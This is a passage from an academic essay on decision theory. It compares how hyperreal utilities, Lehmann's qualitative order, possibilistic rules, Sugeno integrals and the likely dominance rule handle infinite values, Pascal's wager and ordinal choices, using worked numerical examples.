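The equivalence fails when there are infinitely many states. Halpern imagines a lottery that draws a natural number, with every number equally likely. A nonstandard probability can give each number the same infinitesimal ε, so that a bet on two numbers is better than a bet on one. No sequence of ordinary measures yields these preferences. Since all bets on single numbers tie, each measure would have to give every number the same probability. That probability would have to be zero, because otherwise enough numbers together would have a probability above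 1. Any two numbers together would then also have probability zero under every measure, so a bet on two would tie with a bet on one.

In this lottery, every number is infinitely unlikely, but some number is certain to come up. Ranks can't represent this because they don't let small chances add up. Infinitesimal chances do add up, but the total of any finite number of them is still infinitesimal. An operator who gave each of the thousand faults an infinitesimal probability would therefore refuse the insurance, just as the operator with ranks did.

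### Lehmann's qualitative order

Hyperreal numbers record every difference, however slight, but Lehmann wants to ignore some differences. In *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, Lehmann imagines someone who is indifferent between betting that a die will land on six and betting that it will land on four. The person remains indifferent if the first bet also wins when the die comes to rest on one of its twelve edges, because that is so unlikely. Yet the same person prefers a bet that wins on any of the twelve edges to a bet that wins on only one particular edge.

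Expected utility can't represent these preferences. The first indifference would mean that landing on an edge has probability zero, and then the number of winning edges shouldn't matter. The usual order of the hyperreals doesn't work either, since it makes "six or an edge" strictly better than "six". Lehmann therefore changes how we compare the numbers. For positive $x$ and $y$, he calls $x$ *qualitatively larger* than $y$, written $x\succ y$, when

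$$\frac{x-y}{x}\ \text{ is positive and not infinitesimal.}$$

Let each edge have infinitesimal probability ε. Twelve edges are qualitatively more likely than one, because (12ε − ε)/(12ε) is 11/12, which is not infinitesimal. Adding 12ε to a probability of about one-sixth makes no qualitative difference. For ordinary real numbers, $x\succ y$ means $x$ is larger than $y$, so the rule still prefers paying 6 to paying 9.5.

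Lehmann gives a full set of axioms for the case in which probabilities are ordinary and utilities may be infinite or infinitesimal. They rely on a relation he calls overriding. One option overrides another if it is better and if, in any lottery between the two, replacing the lesser prize with something even worse makes no difference. He keeps completeness and transitivity, and weakens the other two conditions:

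- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion leaves A's mixture better, unless the third option overrides A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B. Others are worse, unless A overrides B.

Lehmann proves that preferences among lotteries with finitely many outcomes satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank the lotteries by the expected value of some non-negative utility, with expected values compared by $\succ$.

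Lehmann's approach departs from expected utility differently from a lexicographic order, which keeps independence in full. Under full independence, replacing a prize with a worse one always makes a lottery worse, so nothing can override an option that is better than some other option. The exception in Lehmann's continuity condition then never applies, and ordinary continuity holds. A lexicographic order that satisfied all his axioms would therefore be ordinary expected utility. His approach also has the technical advantage that the subjective probabilities it derives from preferences are ordinary numbers, whereas Irving LaValle and Peter Fishburn showed that lexicographic utilities require matrices.

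Under Lehmann's order, the patient prefers any chance of a long life to doing nothing. Because 0.9 is infinitesimal compared with 0.1$w$, she is also indifferent between the two operations in the table, even though one leaves her a few weeks to live if it fails and the other kills her.

Lehmann defends this kind of indifference with a lottery whose main prize is a week in Hawaii. Someone who buys a ticket for the holiday might not care whether losers receive a magazine. If that person had decided after long thought that Hawaii and Paris were equally attractive, it would be odd for the magazine to settle the choice between a Hawaii ticket and a Paris ticket. This is a fair description of how people focus on a main prize, but it is weaker as advice. The ticket holder would rather have a free magazine than nothing, so indifference to it violates strict dominance, as happened with ranks.

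Unlike the order given by expected utility, this order also depends on where we put zero on the utility scale. Utilities of 2ε and ε differ qualitatively, but the difference disappears if we add 1 to both.

Maximin is a special case of Lehmann's rule if we allow negative utilities. For the pump, let a cost of 1,500 have utility −1, and let the lesser costs of 30, 9.5, 6 and 0 have utilities −ε, −ε², −ε³ and −ε⁴. For two negative numbers, the one with the qualitatively smaller absolute value is better. Running on is worth

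$$-0.005-0.05\,\varepsilon-0.945\,\varepsilon^4,$$

which is qualitatively equal to −0.005. This is infinitely worse than −ε² or −ε³, so the three acts come out in the same order as under maximin, however unlikely a crack is.

If two acts share the same worst outcome, Lehmann's version favors the one that makes it less likely, which plain maximin does not. It still gives no advantage to the free contract that caps the bill for a worn pump at 9.5, because a crack is equally likely with or without the contract. With the same utilities, the usual hyperreal order would favor the contract. Lehmann's theorem covers only non-negative utilities, so it doesn't supply axioms for this case.

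### One comparison, four answers

Suppose that $w$ is the value of some infinite good and that we have three options:

- A gives a 0.5 chance of $w$ and a guaranteed 10, so it is worth 0.5$w$ + 10.
- B gives a 0.5 chance of $w$ and a guaranteed 3, so it is worth 0.5$w$ + 3.
- C gives a 0.6 chance of $w$ and nothing else, so it is worth 0.6$w$.

The simplest treatment uses the extended reals, which add a single infinite value, ∞, to the real numbers. Half of ∞ is still ∞, and so is ∞ + 10. Ranks keep only the power of $w$, which is 1 for all three options. To apply Lehmann's order, we calculate

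$$\frac{C-A}{C}=\frac{0.1w-10}{0.6w}=\frac16-\frac{10}{0.6w},\qquad \frac{A-B}{A}=\frac{7}{0.5w+10}.$$

The first ratio is infinitely close to one-sixth, so C is qualitatively better than A. The second is infinitesimal, so A and B tie. With 3 in place of 10, the first calculation also puts C above B.

| Treatment | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reals | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | All tie |
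| Ranks | Order 1 | Order 1 | Order 1 | All tie |
| Lehmann's order | 0.5$w$ + 10 | 0.5$w$ + 3 | 0.6$w$ | C, then A and B together |
| Hyperreal order | 0.5$w$ + 10 | 0.5$w$ + 3 | 0.6$w$ | C, then A, then B |

A lexicographic order that puts the chance of $w$ first gives the same ranking as the hyperreal order. The first two treatments fail to reflect both a real difference in the chance of an infinite good and a guaranteed gain of 7. Lehmann's order recovers the difference in chance, but it still ties A and B, which violates strict dominance.

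### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability should try to believe. Hájek (2003) lays out the argument in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* as a choice between two acts, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are finite.

| Act | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | $a$ |
| Wager against God | $b$ | $c$ |

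However small the probability $p$ of God's existence, wagering for God has infinite expected utility and wagering against has finite expected utility. Critics have disputed almost every premise, for instance by pointing out that many possible gods might reward different beliefs. Hájek argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true.

Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this mixed strategy is half of ∞ plus a finite amount, which is still ∞. Wagering for God only if your lottery ticket wins also has infinite expected utility. Hájek argues that whatever you do, even having a beer, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God. Every act then has infinite expected utility, and decision theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. George Schlesinger suggests breaking ties in favor of the act with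 the highest chance of salvation, but Pascal's argument contains no such rule.

Bradley Monton replies in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* that someone who keeps rolling a die until they get the result on which they have agreed to believe can foresee that they will end up believing, so they might as well believe now. But this assumes they keep rolling. If every act has infinite expected utility, stopping after one failed roll is just as good as rolling again.

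Hyperreal utilities answer the objection more directly. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, replaces ∞ with an infinite hyperreal. If we call it $w$, the advantage of wagering outright over wagering with probability $q$ is

$$p(1-q)(w-b)+(1-p)(1-q)(a-c).$$

If neither $p$ nor $1-q$ is infinitesimal, the first term is infinite and positive while the second is finite, so wagering outright is better. With $p$ = 0.01, wagering outright is worth 0.01$w$ and the coin toss 0.005$w$, each plus a finite amount. Lehmann's order also distinguishes the two options, because the relative difference between their values is about one-half. Ranks and the extended reals do not distinguish them.

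Herzberg also answers Edward McClennen's objection that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't justify maximizing infinite utilities because the theorem assumes continuity. Herzberg proves a hyperreal version in which the mixtures that continuity requires may have infinitesimal probabilities. For example, a guaranteed 1 is better than a $1/(2w)$ chance of winning an infinite amount $w$, which is worth only 0.5. Apart from a technical condition on how one can define the preferences, the other axioms are completeness, transitivity and independence. But they apply to lotteries with infinitesimal chances too, so the hyperreal version requires a person to have even more preferences than the original did.

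Infinitesimal probabilities can also defeat the wager. If $p$ is $1/w$, the chance of salvation contributes only 1 to the expected utility, and a modest earthly benefit could outweigh it. Hájek describes another version with two tiers of value, heavenly and earthly, which still recommends the wager because even an infinitesimal increase in the chance of salvation takes priority over any earthly benefit. Tiers and hyperreals give the same results for A, B and C, but they can give different results when an infinite utility has an infinitesimal probability.

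Hájek also objects that all such repairs conflict with Pascal's view of salvation. Pascal held that adding to an infinite good changes nothing, which fits the idea that salvation is the best possible thing. Adding to ∞ leaves it unchanged, but so does multiplying it by one-half, so mixed strategies are worth as much as wagering outright. An infinite hyperreal $w$ makes mixed strategies worth less, but $w+1$ is better than $w$, and $w^2$ is infinitely better. Hájek saw no prospect of a value that stays the same under addition but shrinks when multiplied by a probability less than 1.

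Herzberg constructs a scale by taking the real numbers and adding a value $qI$ for every probability $q$ above zero, where $I$ is the value of salvation. These values increase with $q$, and adding a real number to $qI$ leaves it unchanged. A and B are then both worth 0.5$I$ and C is worth 0.6$I$, which is the same ranking as Lehmann's. But Herzberg's theorem for this scale assumes that the person is indifferent among all outcomes except salvation, which removes the difference between A's 10 and B's 3 before any calculation starts. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) offers another solution, based on ratios between utilities.

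Herzberg himself doubts that the construction is necessary, since a saved person could be even better off if loved ones were saved too. It is even less necessary outside theology, since someone who gives a long life the value $w$ doesn't have to believe that nothing could be better.

### Sums that never end

So far $w$ has been the value of a single outcome. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses hyperreals to value options made up of infinitely many finite parts. Suppose one future has a utility of 1 every year forever and another has a utility of 2. The total utility of each is ordinarily ∞, although the second is better every year.

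Ord represents a sum by the list of its running totals. The first future has the list 1, 2, 3, …, which defines an infinite number he calls ω, and the second has 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω. A future that is missing its first unit is worth ω − 1, so improving any single year improves the total. Ord also uses these values against Hájek's claim that a one-in-a-million chance of Pascal's wager is as good as the wager. The claim holds if the wager is worth ∞, but a millionth of an infinite hyperreal is a million times smaller than the original.

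The method gives the St. Petersburg game an infinite value of about $\log_2\omega$, which is smaller than any positive real fraction of ω. Any positive real probability of winning ω is therefore better than playing the game for certain. Ord notes that continuity fails here unless one allows infinitesimal probabilities.

This value depends on the order of the sum. Ord adds the possible payments by size and stops at ω. If the sum is taken over the number of coin tosses instead, each possible number adds 1, and the game is worth ω. Two natural ways of listing the same payments give values that differ by an infinite factor.

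The construction also depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter, which determines which sets of positions count as "large". Two lists represent the same number if they match on a large set. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on, so it is infinite and positive if the odd positions form a large set, and infinite and negative if the even positions do. Ord accepts only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, which leaves some futures unranked. Choosing one ultrafilter would rank them all, but nobody can fully specify one.

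It also looks favorable to exchange a guaranteed infinite good worth slightly less than $\log_2\omega$ for a turn at the St. Petersburg game, but anyone who does so is certain to regret it, because every possible payoff is finite. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that an option can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. He also accepts that his theory is fanatical, because it ranks any real chance of an infinite good above every finite good. He would respond by limiting what morality can demand of people, without changing the values.

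### How often does the lower tier decide?

A small difference may be represented in a theory with tiers but never affect a choice. In an example of Halpern's, two states are equally likely under the first measure, and the second measure gives all its probability to state 1. A bet that pays 1 in state 1 is better than a bet that pays 1 in state 2. But if the second bet pays 1.000001, it is better, because the second measure matters only when the expected payments under the first are exactly equal.

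Exact equality is rare in everyday choices. If Hájek is right that almost anything you do has some chance of leading you to believe in God, someone who puts salvation in a higher tier than all other goods would have to choose even lunch by its effect on their chance of salvation. Similarly, if a long life is infinitely better than any sum of money, you should refuse ten million dollars to cross a street when crossing adds even a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Lehmann's order has the same consequence, because it ignores only infinitesimal differences and one in a billion is not infinitesimal. In the earlier comparison, raising B's chance of $w$ from 0.5 to 0.500001 puts B above A under both his order and the hyperreal one, whatever finite sum we add to A.

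In some choices, however, the options tie on the upper tier because they differ only on the lower one. A and B offer the same chance of $w$ because A is B with a larger guaranteed payment, and two futures that differ only in their first year have the same infinite part. In such cases the lower tier prevents the obvious mistake of treating the options as equally good.

A less obvious case, from game theory, led Hammond to infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose a company threatens to start a ruinous price war if a rival enters its market, and in equilibrium the rival is certain to stay out. Entry then has probability zero, so the threat adds nothing to the company's expected costs. A plan to fight, which the company would regret carrying out, therefore has the same ordinary expected utility as a plan that would also make sense if the rival entered. An infinitesimal chance of entry breaks the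 tie in favor of the second plan.

If the lower tier also decides near-ties, for example whenever two chances of $w$ differ by no more than 0.001, "better than" is no longer transitive. Suppose you start with a 0.5 chance of $w$ and are offered a series of exchanges, each of which lowers that chance by 0.001 and adds one dollar. Each exchange is an improvement under this rule, and after 500 of them you have 500 dollars and no chance of $w$. But when the rule is applied directly to the first and last options, the 0.5 chance of $w$ is better than the 500 dollars.

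## What survives when likelihood and value share one ordinal scale?

Ranks, tiers and hyperreal numbers all involve some arithmetic, but grades such as "quite likely" or "very bad" can't be added or multiplied. They allow three operations: taking the higher of two grades, taking the lower, and reversing the scale. Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, built a counterpart of expected utility from these operations. It needs one strong assumption, called commensurability, that likelihood and value share a common scale.

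### A pessimistic rule and an optimistic one

A possibility distribution, written π, gives each state a grade between 0 and 1. Grade 1 means the state would be no surprise, and grade 0 means it is impossible. At least one state must have grade 1. The grades only mark positions on a scale, so 0.8 isn't twice as possible as 0.4. An event takes the highest grade among its states, so, as with ranks, many small possibilities never add up to a large one.

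Let utilities lie between 0 and 1 on the same scale. The pessimistic and optimistic values of an act $f$ are

$$V^-(f)=\min_s\max\{1-\pi(s),\,u(f(s))\},\qquad V^+(f)=\max_s\min\{\pi(s),\,u(f(s))\}.$$

The pessimistic rule rates an act by its most worrying state, one that is both plausible and bad. However bad the outcome in a state $s$, it can't lower the act's value below $1-\pi(s)$, the degree to which $s$ is implausible. An act therefore has a high pessimistic value only if it turns out well in every fairly plausible state. The optimistic rule rates an act by its most promising state, so a single plausible state with a good outcome is enough for a high value. If every state has possibility 1, the pessimistic rule becomes Abraham Wald's maximin rule and the optimistic rule becomes maximax.

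Suppose the pump's operator assigns utility 1 to a cost of 0, 0.9 to a cost of 6, 0.8 to 9.5, 0.6 to 30 and 0 to 1,500.

| Act | Sound (possibility 1) | Worn (0.5) | Cracked (0.15) | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Dear inspection | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cheap inspection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The pessimistic rule gives running on a value of 0.6, the lowest of 1 from the sound state, max{0.5, 0.6} = 0.6 from the worn state and max{0.85, 0} = 0.85 from the cracked state. It therefore favours the cheap inspection. The optimistic rule favours running on because a sound pump is fully possible. Both rules rank the cheap inspection above the expensive one because an act with the same outcome in every state has the utility of that outcome.

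### Medians in place of averages

Both rules are special cases of a formula called the Sugeno integral, after Michio Sugeno. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (first presented in 1998), use it for any measure of confidence σ that gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never gives a larger set of states a lower grade than a smaller one. The value of an act is

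$$S(f)=\max_x\min\{u(x),\;\sigma(f\text{ yields }x\text{ or something better})\}.$$

Each outcome of an act gets the lower of two grades, one for how good the outcome is and one for how confident one can be of doing at least that well. The act's value is the highest of these lower grades.

If σ is possibility, the formula gives the optimistic value. If σ is necessity, it gives the pessimistic one. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility that it doesn't happen, so it measures how sure one is of the event. For running on, the necessity of paying nothing is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the necessity of paying at most 30 is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The operator is certain to pay at most 1,500. The value is therefore

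$$\max\{\min(1,\,0.5),\;\min(0.6,\,0.85),\;\min(0,\,1)\}=0.6,$$

as before.

The Sugeno integral is a kind of median, whereas expected utility is an average. For an act with two possible outcomes, the integral is the middle of three grades: the two utilities and the confidence in getting the better outcome. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with a driver choosing a route to a meeting. The driver will be slightly late if the road is clear and very late if there is a traffic jam. Let these outcomes have utilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the driver's confidence in a clear road is 0.9, the route is worth 0.8, as if the road were certain to be clear. If the confidence is 0.1, the route is worth 0.2, as if a jam were certain. If the confidence is between 0.2 and 0.8, the route's value equals the confidence.

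Their second example is a lottery whose prize changes from a trip to the seaside to a less attractive trip to the mountains. An expected utility maximizer ranks the new lottery below both the old one and a guaranteed trip to the mountains. Under the Sugeno integral, the new lottery must tie with one or the other. Suppose the seaside is worth 0.9, the mountains 0.6 and no trip 0. If the confidence in winning is 0.4, both lotteries are worth 0.4. If it is 0.7, the new lottery is worth 0.6, the same as a guaranteed trip to the mountains.

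Dubois and colleagues object that averaging treats a decision as if one faced it repeatedly, whereas their approach is meant for decisions taken once. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions already apply to a single choice, so a defender of the median needs conditions that are at least as convincing. The central condition is that if an act $g$ and a guaranteed outcome $y$ are both better than an act $f$, then lowering all of $g$'s outcomes above $y$ to $y$ must leave $g$ better than $f$. A second condition is the counterpart for raising bad outcomes. Together with completeness, transitivity, a weak form of monotonicity and the requirement that not everything be equally good, these conditions characterize the Sugeno integral.

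Expected utility violates the first condition. Let $f$ pay 3 with probability 0.93 and 100 otherwise, for an expected value of 9.79. Let $g$ pay 1,000 with probability 0.93 and 2 otherwise. Both $g$ and a guaranteed 10 are better than $f$. But if we cap $g$ at 10, its expected value falls to 9.44, and $f$ is better. Preferring $f$ looks reasonable here, because the capped act has lost almost all of its advantage and might still pay as little as 2. The condition describes how medians behave but doesn't give much reason to prefer them.

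### How do the two scales fit together?

The possibilistic rules use only comparisons, but they sometimes depend on more than the order of the states and the order of the outcomes. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, use two examples to show when this happens.

Both examples have two states and four outcomes, with $x_1$ the best and $x_4$ the worst. Act $f$ yields $x_1$ in state 1 and $x_4$ in state 2. Act $g$ yields $x_2$ in state 1 and $x_3$ in state 2. In the first example, the states are equally plausible, so each has probability 0.5 or possibility 1. The rows of the table give two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes the same way.

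| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Expected utility of $f$ and $g$ | Pessimistic value of $f$ and $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.4 |

Expected utility ranks $f$ above $g$ in the first row and $g$ above $f$ in the second. The pessimistic rule ranks $g$ above $f$ in both, because with equally plausible states it is maximin, which depends only on the order of the outcomes.

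In the second example, state 1 is more plausible. Its possibility is 1 and that of state 2 is 0.5.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Pessimistic value of $f$ | Pessimistic value of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Now the pessimistic rule reverses too, although neither the order of the states nor the order of the outcomes has changed. State 2 can't lower an act's value below 0.5. In the first row, every outcome is already below 0.5, so state 2 has no influence and $f$ wins because it is better in state 1. In the second row, every outcome is above 0.5, so state 2 counts in full and $g$ wins because its worst outcome is better. The optimistic rule reverses in the same way if one act yields $x_3$ in state 1 and $x_1$ in state 2, and the other yields $x_2$ and $x_4$.

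The missing information is how the grades of likelihood rank among the grades of value. The pessimistic formula hides this judgement in the expression "1 minus possibility", which turns a grade of plausibility into one that can be compared with a utility. *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012) makes the same point about the rule's advice to choose acts whose highly plausible outcomes are all good. What counts as "highly plausible" depends on this conversion.

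One can obtain the conversion by asking people to compare bets with guaranteed outcomes. A bet that costs 1,500 if the pump is cracked and nothing otherwise has a pessimistic value of 1 minus the possibility of a crack. The operator in our example ranks this bet between certain costs of 6 and 9.5, which agrees with its expected cost of 7.5. The bet's grade is then between 0.9 and 0.8, say 0.85, so a crack has possibility 0.15. The operator ranks a similar bet on wear, with an expected cost of 75, between certain costs of 30 and 1,500. Its grade is 0.5, so wear has possibility 0.5.

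These answers exist only if the operator can compare every bet with every guaranteed outcome. Savage's first postulate, which makes preferences over all acts complete, therefore introduces commensurability. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* describes commensurability as a strong assumption that classical utility theory shares. The possibilistic rules need fewer judgements than expected utility, since the operator only has to place each bet among a few grades, but they need more than separate orderings of likelihood and value.

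Careful answers don't prevent large errors. The operator's grades agree with expected cost on both bets, yet the pessimistic rule makes continuing to run, which has an expected cost of 9, exactly as bad as a certain cost of 30.

### The drowning effect

Suppose that two states are both fully possible and that we have two acts. One has utility 0.2 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, and the other has 0.2 and 0.3. The pessimistic value of each is

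$$\min\{\max(0,\,0.2),\,\max(0,\,0.9)\}=\min\{\max(0,\,0.2),\,\max(0,\,0.3)\}=0.2.$$

The rule treats them as equally good, although the first act strictly dominates the second. This is the drowning effect. A minimum or maximum keeps only one state's contribution, so differences in the other states disappear. The optimistic rule has the same fault, since it assigns 0.9 to both an act with utilities (0.9, 0.8) and an act with utilities (0.9, 0.2).

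A better outcome never lowers an act's value under either rule, but it may not raise it. Suppose the manufacturer offers the pump's operator a free warranty that cuts the cost of a crack from 1,500 to 50. The expected cost of running on falls from 9.0 to 1.75, well below the price of either inspection. But the cracked state already contributed 0.85 to the pessimistic calculation and wear fixes the result at 0.6, so the value of running on doesn't change. The pessimist therefore still buys the cheap inspection.

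The sure-thing principle fails for the same reason. If all three acts cost nothing when the pump is worn, their pessimistic values are 0.85 for running on, 0.8 for the expensive inspection and 0.9 for the cheap one. If all three cost 300 in that state, an outcome graded below 0.5, wear contributes 0.5 to each act and they all tie. Changing a shared outcome can never reverse a preference under the pessimistic or optimistic rule, because it only changes a term that both acts have in common, but it can under the general Sugeno integral. As Dubois and colleagues point out, some measures of confidence make "C or D" more likely than "B or D" but "B or E" more likely than "C or E". Someone with such a measure switches from betting on C to betting on B when the other state in which both bets win changes from D to E.

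Ties are also unavoidable for a simpler reason. Every step in the two formulas returns a grade already on the scale, so an act's value under either rule is always one of those grades. With $m$ levels and $n$ states, there are $m^n$ ways to assign utilities to states but at most $m$ values. For example, two states and eleven levels give 121 possible acts but at most eleven values. If both states are fully possible, 21 of those acts share the lowest pessimistic value, including one that gives the best outcome in one state and the worst in the other.

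In *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, Dubois and Fargier acknowledge that a coarse value scale makes such rules poor at discriminating between acts. A finer scale would separate more acts but wouldn't remove the drowning effect. The acts (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.3) tie even if every real number between 0 and 1 is a separate grade.

The drowning effect follows from the axioms. To get the pessimistic rule, *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* adds a condition called Pessimism. Under this condition, if the states are divided into two groups and replacing an act's outcomes in one group with those of another act makes it better, then making the replacement in the other group instead must not. For example, if an act is worth 0.2 in each of two equally plausible states, raising its outcome to 0.9 in state 1 must be as good as raising it to 0.9 in state 2. If either change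 made the act better, both would, which Pessimism forbids. So neither does, and strict dominance fails. A similar condition called Optimism leads to the optimistic rule and to the same problem with losses.

*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* also derives both rules from preferences between acts, which it presents as a way to test the theory against people's choices. The warranty would be a good test, since few operators would refuse a free warranty. *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (Fargier and Sabbadin, 2003) calls the possibilistic rules "inefficient" because they violate strict dominance, and proposes refinements that restore it.

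### Is the pessimist merely cautious?

The drowning effect explains why a sure loss of $1,000 is rated as good as a gamble between that loss and an equally possible gain of $1,000,000, a result Giang and Shenoy objected to. If the loss has utility 0.4, the gamble's pessimistic value is also 0.4. Giang and Shenoy state the general result in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2013, first presented in 2001). A pessimist is indifferent between the worst prize for certain and a gamble that might yield the best prize instead. An optimist makes the opposite mistake and is indifferent between the best prize for certain and a gamble that might yield the worst.

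Defenders of the pessimistic rule usually say that it expresses a moderate and realistic caution. *Using arguments for making decisions* describes it as less pessimistic than maximin because it considers the worst *plausible* outcomes and neglects extremely unusual ones. This is an advantage. Suppose the gain remains fully possible but the loss has possibility 0.5. The gamble is then worth at least 0.5, which is better than the sure loss at 0.4, whereas maximin would still rank the two equally. The gamble's value falls to 0.4 only if the loss has possibility 0.6 or more.

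But caution can't explain indifference when the loss is fully possible, because the gamble can't lose more than the 1,000 dollars that the alternative loses for certain. Caution matters only if the sure loss is slightly smaller. If it is 999 dollars, and the scale distinguishes 999 from 1,000, the pessimist strictly prefers the sure loss. The pessimist then gives up a fully plausible chance of a million dollars to avoid the risk of losing one more dollar.

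Giang and Shenoy also object that a user must choose between the two rules before making any decision, with no guidance from the theory. Someone who is neither a pessimist nor an optimist has no rule to follow. In expected utility theory, by contrast, cautious and adventurous people obey the same axioms and differ only in their utilities.

Giang and Shenoy (2005), in *Decision Making on the Sole Basis of Statistical Likelihood*, show how a person's utilities could also express pessimism. An arbiter secretly picks one of two hypotheses and generates an observation from it. A gamble pays one dollar if the first hypothesis is true and nothing if the second is. Suppose the observation fits both equally well. Someone who would pay at most 30 cents for the gamble acts as if the first hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.3, and so expects the worse result. Someone who would pay at most 70 cents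 is an optimist. Both can obey the same axioms, and people with attitudes between these two can name prices between 30 and 70 cents.

Their own theory, adapted to possibility, includes the pessimistic and optimistic rules as special cases, but it still leaves many ties. *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (Weng, 2012) gives an example with five outcomes and eleven grades of possibility. A guaranteed second-best outcome ties with a gamble in which the best and second-best outcomes are equally possible, although the gamble can only turn out as well or better. Weng's formula gives 61,051 different gambles over the five outcomes. The pessimistic rule assigns them at most 11 different values, and the combined theory assigns 21. With Weng's utilities, 19,051 of the gambles, nearly a third, share the middle value, including every gamble in which the best and worst outcomes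 are both fully possible, regardless of how possible the other outcomes are.

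## Can two separate rankings settle a choice?

To use the pessimistic and optimistic rules, the operator must say, for example, whether the implausibility of a crack is a higher or lower grade than the value of paying 9.5. Many people couldn't answer that, but could still say that a sound pump is likelier than a faulty one and that paying 6 is better than paying 9.5. Suppose we have only these two orderings, one of events by likelihood and one of outcomes by value, with no common scale. For any two acts, we can still divide the states into those where the first does better, those where the second does better and those where they do equally well. A natural rule is to choose the act that does better in the likelier of the first two groups.

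### The likely dominance rule

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (first presented in 1997), proposed this as a general method. Write $[f\ge g]$ for the event that the outcome of $f$ is at least as good as that of $g$. Then $f$ is at least as good as $g$ exactly when

$$[f\ge g]\ \text{ is at least as likely as }\ [g\ge f].$$

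States in which the two acts tie belong to both events. If likelihood is probability, these states add the same amount to each event, so $f$ beats $g$ when "$f$ does better" is more likely than "$g$ does better". Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, call this the likely dominance rule. They trace a similar idea for known probabilities to a 1953 suggestion by Weaver, and mention experiments by Blavatskyy that support it as a description of how people choose.

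Running on does better than either inspection if the pump is sound and worse if it is faulty. The operator's only judgement about likelihood is that the pump is more likely to be sound than faulty, which puts running on first. The cheap inspection comes second because it does better than the expensive one in every state.

Fargier and Perny prove that the rule also passes two tests that ranks and possibilistic values failed: it satisfies the sure-thing principle and, if it ranks every pair of acts, strict dominance. The operator therefore accepts the free warranty against cracks, which the pessimistic rule treated as worthless.

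But the likely dominance rule has no place for the size of a gain or loss. The operator would run the pump uninspected even if a crack cost 1,500,000, and even if an inspection cost one dollar. With numerical probabilities, the rule says that $f$ beats $g$ when

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\operatorname{sgn}[u(f(s))-u(g(s))]>0,$$

where sgn turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1, and leaves 0 alone. Without sgn, this would be the formula for comparing expected utilities.

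### Why would anyone have to choose this way?

Fargier and Perny defend the rule with a condition called ordinal invariance (Dubois, Fargier and Perny, 2003, *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*). If, in every state, act $f$ compares with act $g$ in the same way as $f'$ compares with $g'$ (better, worse or equal), then the preference between $f$ and $g$ must be the same as that between $f'$ and $g'$.

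Expected utility violates this condition. Lowering the cost of a crack from 1,500 to 800 makes running on the best act, even though running on is still better than the cheap inspection only when the pump is sound.

Suppose someone can compare any two guaranteed outcomes, considers every act at least as good as itself, and satisfies Savage's third postulate, which says that learning which event has occurred never changes a preference between outcomes. Fargier and Perny prove that this person satisfies ordinal invariance if and only if they follow the likely dominance rule for some ordering of events. The theorem doesn't assume that preferences among acts are complete or transitive. *Qualitative decision theory: from Savage's axioms to nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dubois, Fargier, Perny and colleagues, 2002) develops the same approach as a variant of Savage's theory.

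We can see why ordinal invariance leads to the rule by replacing the two acts with two bets:

1. Let A be the event that $f$ is at least as good as $g$, and B the event that $g$ is at least as good as $f$. Every state belongs to at least one of them.
2. Choose a good prize and a bad one. Let $f'$ pay the good prize in A and the bad one elsewhere, and let $g'$ pay the good prize in B and the bad one elsewhere.
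3. Where $f$ is strictly better, the state is in A but not in B, so $f'$ pays the good prize and $g'$ the bad one. Where $g$ is strictly better, the reverse happens. Where they tie, both bets pay the good prize.
4. The bets therefore compare in every state just as $f$ and $g$ do, and ordinal invariance requires the same preference between them. But to prefer betting on A to betting on B for the same prizes is, by Savage's definition, to think A likelier.

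The argument is short because ordinal invariance already contains most of the rule. Bouyssou and Pirlot object that the condition applies only to rules of this kind, so it doesn't show clearly how these rules differ from expected utility.

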